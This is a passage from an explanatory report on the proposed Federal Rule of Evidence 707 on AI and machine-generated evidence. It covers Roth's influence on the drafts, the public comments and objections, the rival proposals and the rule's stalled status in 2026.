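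The definition does not require a system to learn. A genotyping program is clearly machine-based, and people set its objective of comparing two explanations of a DNA mixture. The rest of the definition is harder to apply, because a likelihood ratio does not recommend or decide anything and concerns data the laboratory already has. A prosecutor could argue that it is a calculation, not a prediction, and that a number in a report does not influence any "environment".

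The defense could reply that each half of the ratio is a prediction in the statistical sense, since it gives the probability of the data if one explanation is true. It could also cite the note, which describes AI more broadly as using a computer to "make predictions or draw inferences from existing data". That description fits a genotyping program well. The defense probably has the better argument, but its best support is in the note, not the rule's text. If the defense lost, the prosecution would again have to show only relevance and authenticity, and the rule would not cover the software that Roth has used to show why it is needed.

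Breath-testing machines may be more likely to fall outside the definition. Roth warned Capra that the term "artificial intelligence" might exclude blood-alcohol software, even though such software has always called for *Daubert* analysis when an expert uses it. In his memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra noted that Roth acknowledged that coverage depends on how the rule defines the term. He also suggested that covering too little might be better than covering too much.

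Capra had little legal objection to "machine-generated". He wrote that the 2025 draft could have said just "evidence" and covered the same things, because only the condition about Rule 702 limited its scope. He recommended a narrower term because of "the politics of rulemaking", after lawyers complained that the draft would cover their faxes and emails. The redraft thus replaces "machine-generated", which excluded nothing important, with a term that might exclude genotyping software. The committee could reduce this doubt by naming such software in the note.

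### Evidence of Roth's influence

Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes Roth as the person "who had the original idea for the rule". The 2025 and 2026 drafts support this description, since both include the condition that evidence would fall under Rule 702 "if testified to by a witness", which derives from her 2023 submission.

Her influence on the redraft is clearest in the note. The passages about research licenses and about disclosure "analogous" to a human expert's follow her wording closely, and neither appeared in the 2025 version. Capra also borrowed wording from other contributors. Another new passage, about what records a system keeps and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited", repeats a phrase from a comment by the lawyer Robert Thies.

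The evidence is weaker for the other changes that match her requests. The redraft's four tests closely resemble the text she proposed, but both copy Rule 702, so the resemblance proves little. Many kinds of critics wanted to delete "simple scientific instruments". In their statements to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, asked for a clearer or narrower rule. The Association for Justice also suggested judicial notice for ordinary devices. The ACLU pressed harder than Roth for an expert requirement. Roth did not ask for the notice provision. The Justice Department and others asked for one, and Furman raised the idea himself at the January hearing.

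Capra also asked Roth for her opinion of a rival draft that three lawyers had submitted, and he and Furman agreed with her about its defects. This exchange is better evidence of her standing with the committee than her presence at its meetings. She attended online in November 2025 and was one of four invited guests in May 2026, but not all the guests came to discuss AI. The federal defender Jami Johnson, for example, spoke about the records of Indian tribes.

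At its May meeting the committee decided not to publish the redraft yet. The decision resembles Roth's suggestion of a delay, but Furman credits Judge James Dever, the chair of the Standing Committee, who proposed that experts in technology and law examine the text first. Capra had separately suggested holding the rule until the committee was ready to publish it with one on deepfakes.

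## Objections to Rule 707 and the rival proposals

The published draft of Rule 707 drew 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, three commenters supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

The count shows that few people liked the draft as it stood, but not what they wanted instead. Some opponents thought the rule would shut out evidence that courts admit every day, while others thought it would let in too much. One lawyer in the second group wanted the profession to be "pushing hard against the introduction of AI evidence". The three lawyers who submitted the rival draft that Roth criticized also opposed Rule 707, although they agreed that courts need a rule. The count also gives equal weight to a comment from a few law students and one from the Justice Department, the country's largest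 litigator.

### Is there a gap to fill?

The Justice Department argues that nobody has shown a need for the rule. In a letter included in the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, it said there were few or no concrete examples of the existing rules failing in litigation. Without examples, it argued, the committee can't judge the size of the problem or write a rule that fits it. Courts already require authentication, test experts' methods under Rule 702 and hear objections when a lay witness testifies from specialized knowledge. The Department would let judges work out the rest case by case. Elizabeth Shapiro, its representative on the committee, told the May meeting that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that the Department would rather have no Rule 707.

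The Department also wrote that public comment had "overwhelmingly" favored more study, but Capra counted 24 commenters who wanted a rule now and 12 who thought it premature, among those who addressed timing. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association was among those who preferred to wait. Its view deserves some weight because magistrate judges often rule on expert evidence.

Criminal defense lawyers say courts already face this problem. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that case agents and records custodians present analytical results in court even though they did not design or test the tools and can't explain them. The ACLU says much the same about police officers.

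The reported cases Roth cites, *Daniels* and *Gafford*, are less clear. *Daniels* involved a worrying attempt to use lay testimony, but the judge refused it, as the Department says judges will do. In *Gafford* the court accepted the AirTag's location, but the woman who mailed the device had tested it first, and the evidence may not have needed an expert. Neither court let a lay witness present a disputed conclusion of the kind an expert would normally give.

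Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also discusses a facial recognition case, *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025). A man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a false match. The database consisted mostly of people of color who had received traffic tickets. The officers had no training in the software, and the court allowed his claim that the department had failed to train them. The ruling was about police training, and a rule on what juries may hear would not have prevented the arrest.

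The Department's best example may be *United States v. Gogic* (2025), the New York case about decrypted messages. Three defense experts said, among other things, that AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets and that somebody had modified the data several times. The judge excluded the spreadsheets because the government had not authenticated them. Capra replied that the judge had arguably erred, since authentication is not supposed to test reliability. If Capra is right, the defendant was protected only because the judge read more into the authentication rule than it contains.

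Capra has the stronger argument about the text of the rules. Several appeals courts have held that a judge weighing evidence under Rule 403 must assume it is true when assessing its value. In 2013 one of them ruled that a trial judge had made a legal error by excluding a birth certificate because the judge did not trust it. A judge who doubted the likelihood ratio in the pistol example would have the same difficulty, because a ratio of one million, if true, is strong proof. The Department also pointed to Rule 611(a), which lets judges control how parties present evidence. But in 2021 Capra had identified 25 kinds of action courts had taken under that rule, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

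So the rules have a gap, but there is little evidence that it causes wrong verdicts. The shortage of cases doesn't prove that the problem is rare, because a defense lawyer with no rule to invoke has little reason to object, and judges seldom write opinions about evidence they admit without a dispute. But there would be just as few opinions if lawyers hardly ever offered such evidence.

### Which machines would the rule cover?

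The American Association for Justice objected that "machine-generated" covers evidence from everything from appliances to mobile devices, most of which courts readily accept from lay witnesses. Sean Domnick, a lawyer, made the same objection and listed text messages, phone photographs, geolocation information, credit-card records and electronic health records as examples. The rule's breadth worries plaintiffs' lawyers for a practical reason. Someone injured by a truck may need to show where the truck was and whether its driver was texting, and a reliability hearing on each point could cost more than a small claim is worth.

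Capra answered that none of these examples would need an expert witness, so the rule would not cover them. This is convincing for a text message or a photograph. Location data is a harder case, and Capra's memorandum is inconsistent about it. He wrote that nothing on Domnick's list would amount to expert testimony, yet he called *Gafford*, where the disputed evidence was a tracking device's location, "exactly the kind of case that can happen" without Rule 702's standards. Opposing lawyers will surely dispute whether the rule covers location data.

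Several commenters wanted the rule's coverage to depend on what the machine does. The Marsh Law Firm suggested asking whether a device "measures or infers". The New York City Bar Association proposed limiting the rule to "inferential" evidence, and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, preferred the term "machine opinions".

Owens and Roth drew a similar line at the May meeting, using Cellebrite as their example. Copying a phone's contents may need no expert, but software that analyzes those contents to identify a suspect's key contacts does the work of an expert. The distinction is easy to apply to Cellebrite because copying and analysis are separate steps. It is harder to apply to an AirTag, because its position is calculated but most people would call it a measurement.

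The redraft's change to "artificial intelligence" dealt with the complaints about faxes and emails but did not satisfy the Justice Department. Shapiro said that many tools used in court combine AI with other technology, and that the redraft's definition of AI differs from the Department's own. She also thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect tools that courts already accept. Roth predicted that courts would settle on which technologies qualify after a transition period. She considered that better than admitting analytical output without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

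The Department was also concerned that parties might choose strategically which disputes to fight, because hearings under Rule 707 would often be about a tool rather than one expert's opinion, and a single ruling could affect many later cases. This could happen, but the risk already exists whenever an expert relies on widely used software.

### Must an expert always appear?

The ACLU strongly favors a rule but would require an expert in every case. It argues that a lay witness doesn't know how the tool works and that nobody can cross-examine a document. The document also often comes from the company that sells the tool to the police. The ACLU adds that even an accurate technology can fail in a particular case because nobody calibrated the device or updated the software. This last point is hard to answer with validation studies, because they measure how a system generally performs and cannot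 reveal a fault in one machine on a given day.

Most commenters who addressed the question also wanted an expert at the judge's hearing. They included Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers that usually represents different interests from the ACLU.

Capra saw much merit in this cautious approach but had two reservations, one of which was that a strict requirement might become outdated. Jeffrey Fazio, a lawyer developing an AI platform, told the committee that systems could verify their own output well enough to meet Rule 702's standards without a human sponsor. Capra noted Fazio's personal interest and doubted that such systems exist yet. But if they are developed, the committee would need years to amend the rule.

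Another objection was cost. Stephen Herman, a lawyer who testified against the rule, argued that the expense of proving reliability would violate plaintiffs' Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury trial. Capra replied that the rule exists because some parties leave out the expert to save money. That is a good reply to a prosecutor with a crime laboratory, but it is less satisfactory for a plaintiff with a modest claim, who may never have had the money for an expert.

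The Justice Department warned of a different expense, since an expert who uses an AI tool but can't vouch for it might need a second expert who can. But Rule 702 already lets a judge exclude an opinion if the expert can't show that the underlying tool is reliable, so Rule 707 would add little to that burden.

Positions largely depend on who expects to offer the evidence. The ACLU and the federal defenders, who speak for people who usually have machine-generated evidence used against them, want more scrutiny. Prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers want less scrutiny, and they more often have to prove a case with such evidence.

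The redraft ordinarily makes the proponent "provide" an expert. Roth took this to mean that the expert need not always testify, since parties already submit experts' conclusions by affidavit in *Daubert* hearings. An affidavit costs less than live testimony, but the other side can't question it, which was the ACLU's complaint about documents. Roth also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert.

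Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave, the three lawyers with the rival draft, would have gone further than the ACLU. Under their version, AI output could never serve as expert testimony. A human expert could rely on it after showing that the system was reliable for the task, and a party could still offer output as "ordinary fact evidence" under the existing rules. Roth told Capra that the draft had three defects:

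- It defined an AI system as one that cannot be cross-examined, which might exempt any system that can answer questions, as many now can.
- It might bar even a thermometer reading unless an expert came with it.
- Its exception for "ordinary fact evidence" could swallow the rule. A prosecutor might, for example, call the likelihood ratio in the pistol case a fact.

### Is Rule 702 the right model?

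Some critics agree that machines need scrutiny but want standards written specifically for machines. The Center for Democracy and Technology and five other groups argued that Rule 702 focuses on a witness's knowledge and experience, while an AI system's reliability depends on things like the quality of its training data. A submission to the January 15 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms suited to machines and algorithms.

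The Washington Legal Foundation made a stronger argument, that machine output offered without an expert should meet a higher standard than Rule 702 sets. Rule 702 requires only that an opinion be more likely than not reliable, which is enough because the other side will cross-examine the expert afterwards. Without an expert, the output doesn't get that second check.

Capra's main objection to separate standards, in his memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, is that the same program would face one test when an expert relies on it and another when no expert testifies. A judge might have to exclude its output under one rule and admit it under the other. He also matched each of five factors that the Innocence Project wanted in a freestanding rule to Rule 702. For instance, whether the data represent the population in the case is a question about sufficient facts or data, and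 an error in a particular run bears on whether the method was reliable and reliably applied.

Two recent decisions support him. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a federal court in Delaware excluded the testimony of a damages expert who had used a commercial tool's scores to value patents but could not explain how the tool calculated them. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. The New York court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time from the same prompt, and found no evidence that it was reliable. Although *Weber* was a state case, both courts dealt with opaque software by asking the ordinary questions about an expert's methods.

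A new list of factors would not settle how much variation between runs a court should tolerate. The New York City Bar Association asked whether judges would treat large language models as inherently unreliable because they answer the same prompt differently each time. Roth had told the committee in 2023 that some genotyping programs also vary between runs. A small variation in a likelihood ratio may be harmless, but two different damages figures are not.

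Thomas Allman, who testified at one of the hearings, would instead have strengthened Rule 901(b)(9) by requiring the proponent to show specifically how the AI reached its conclusion. The main objection to this approach comes from Imwinkelried, who argues that the provision does not belong among the authentication rules because their standard of proof is lenient. In a 2025 article in the *Marquette Law Review*, he proposed regulating AI under Rule 702. His criticism supports the committee's choice of model. But repealing Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough, because a machine's output offered without an expert would then face no accuracy test unless another rule supplied one.

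Jeffrey Bellin, who spoke at the same 2023 meeting as Roth, looks to hearsay law instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. Bellin thinks the rules mostly work well, including for experts who use AI, but he agrees that they leave a gap when other witnesses report what a machine concluded. In his example, a police officer or a victim tells the jury that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit, and no evidence rule clearly forbids it. The Justice Department's position is harder to defend because a scholar who prefers a different remedy sees the same gap.

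A hearsay approach would stop the police officer from repeating ChatGPT's answer, and the court would not need a hearing on how the system works. Experts could continue as they do now under Rule 703. But the present definition of hearsay covers only statements by people. Lawmakers or courts would also have to decide which machines to treat as speakers, which would revive the dispute over scope. A bar limited to chatbots might avoid Roth's 2017 objection to excluding all machine output, but it would not cover the likelihood ratio in the pistol case.

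### Where the rule stands

In May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to keep discussing Rule 707 at a conference that fall, focusing on the version that ordinarily requires an expert. Furman's report for the Standing Committee's June meeting therefore asked for no action on the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect, and suggested that the wait might show whether the problem was big enough to justify a rule.

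The committee planned two panels, one of AI specialists and one of lawyers from civil and criminal practice, followed by its own discussion in the afternoon. Members particularly wanted advice on how to define AI and how a party might prove that AI output is reliable. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gives the scheduled date as October 15. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the event was also meant to examine whether the rule was necessary.

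The conference was to consider a companion draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under this draft, a party alleging that generative AI had fabricated an item would need evidence sufficient to support that finding. The proponent would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, and the committee has been refining the draft so that it is ready if needed.

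The committee publishes its minutes in later agenda books, and those for October should show who spoke, whether Roth took part and whether the members voted. The outlook for both drafts is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. According to Bellin's abstract, the proposed federal rule did not survive public comment. That is true of the text published in 2025, but the committee kept the idea in the redraft it sent to the October conference.
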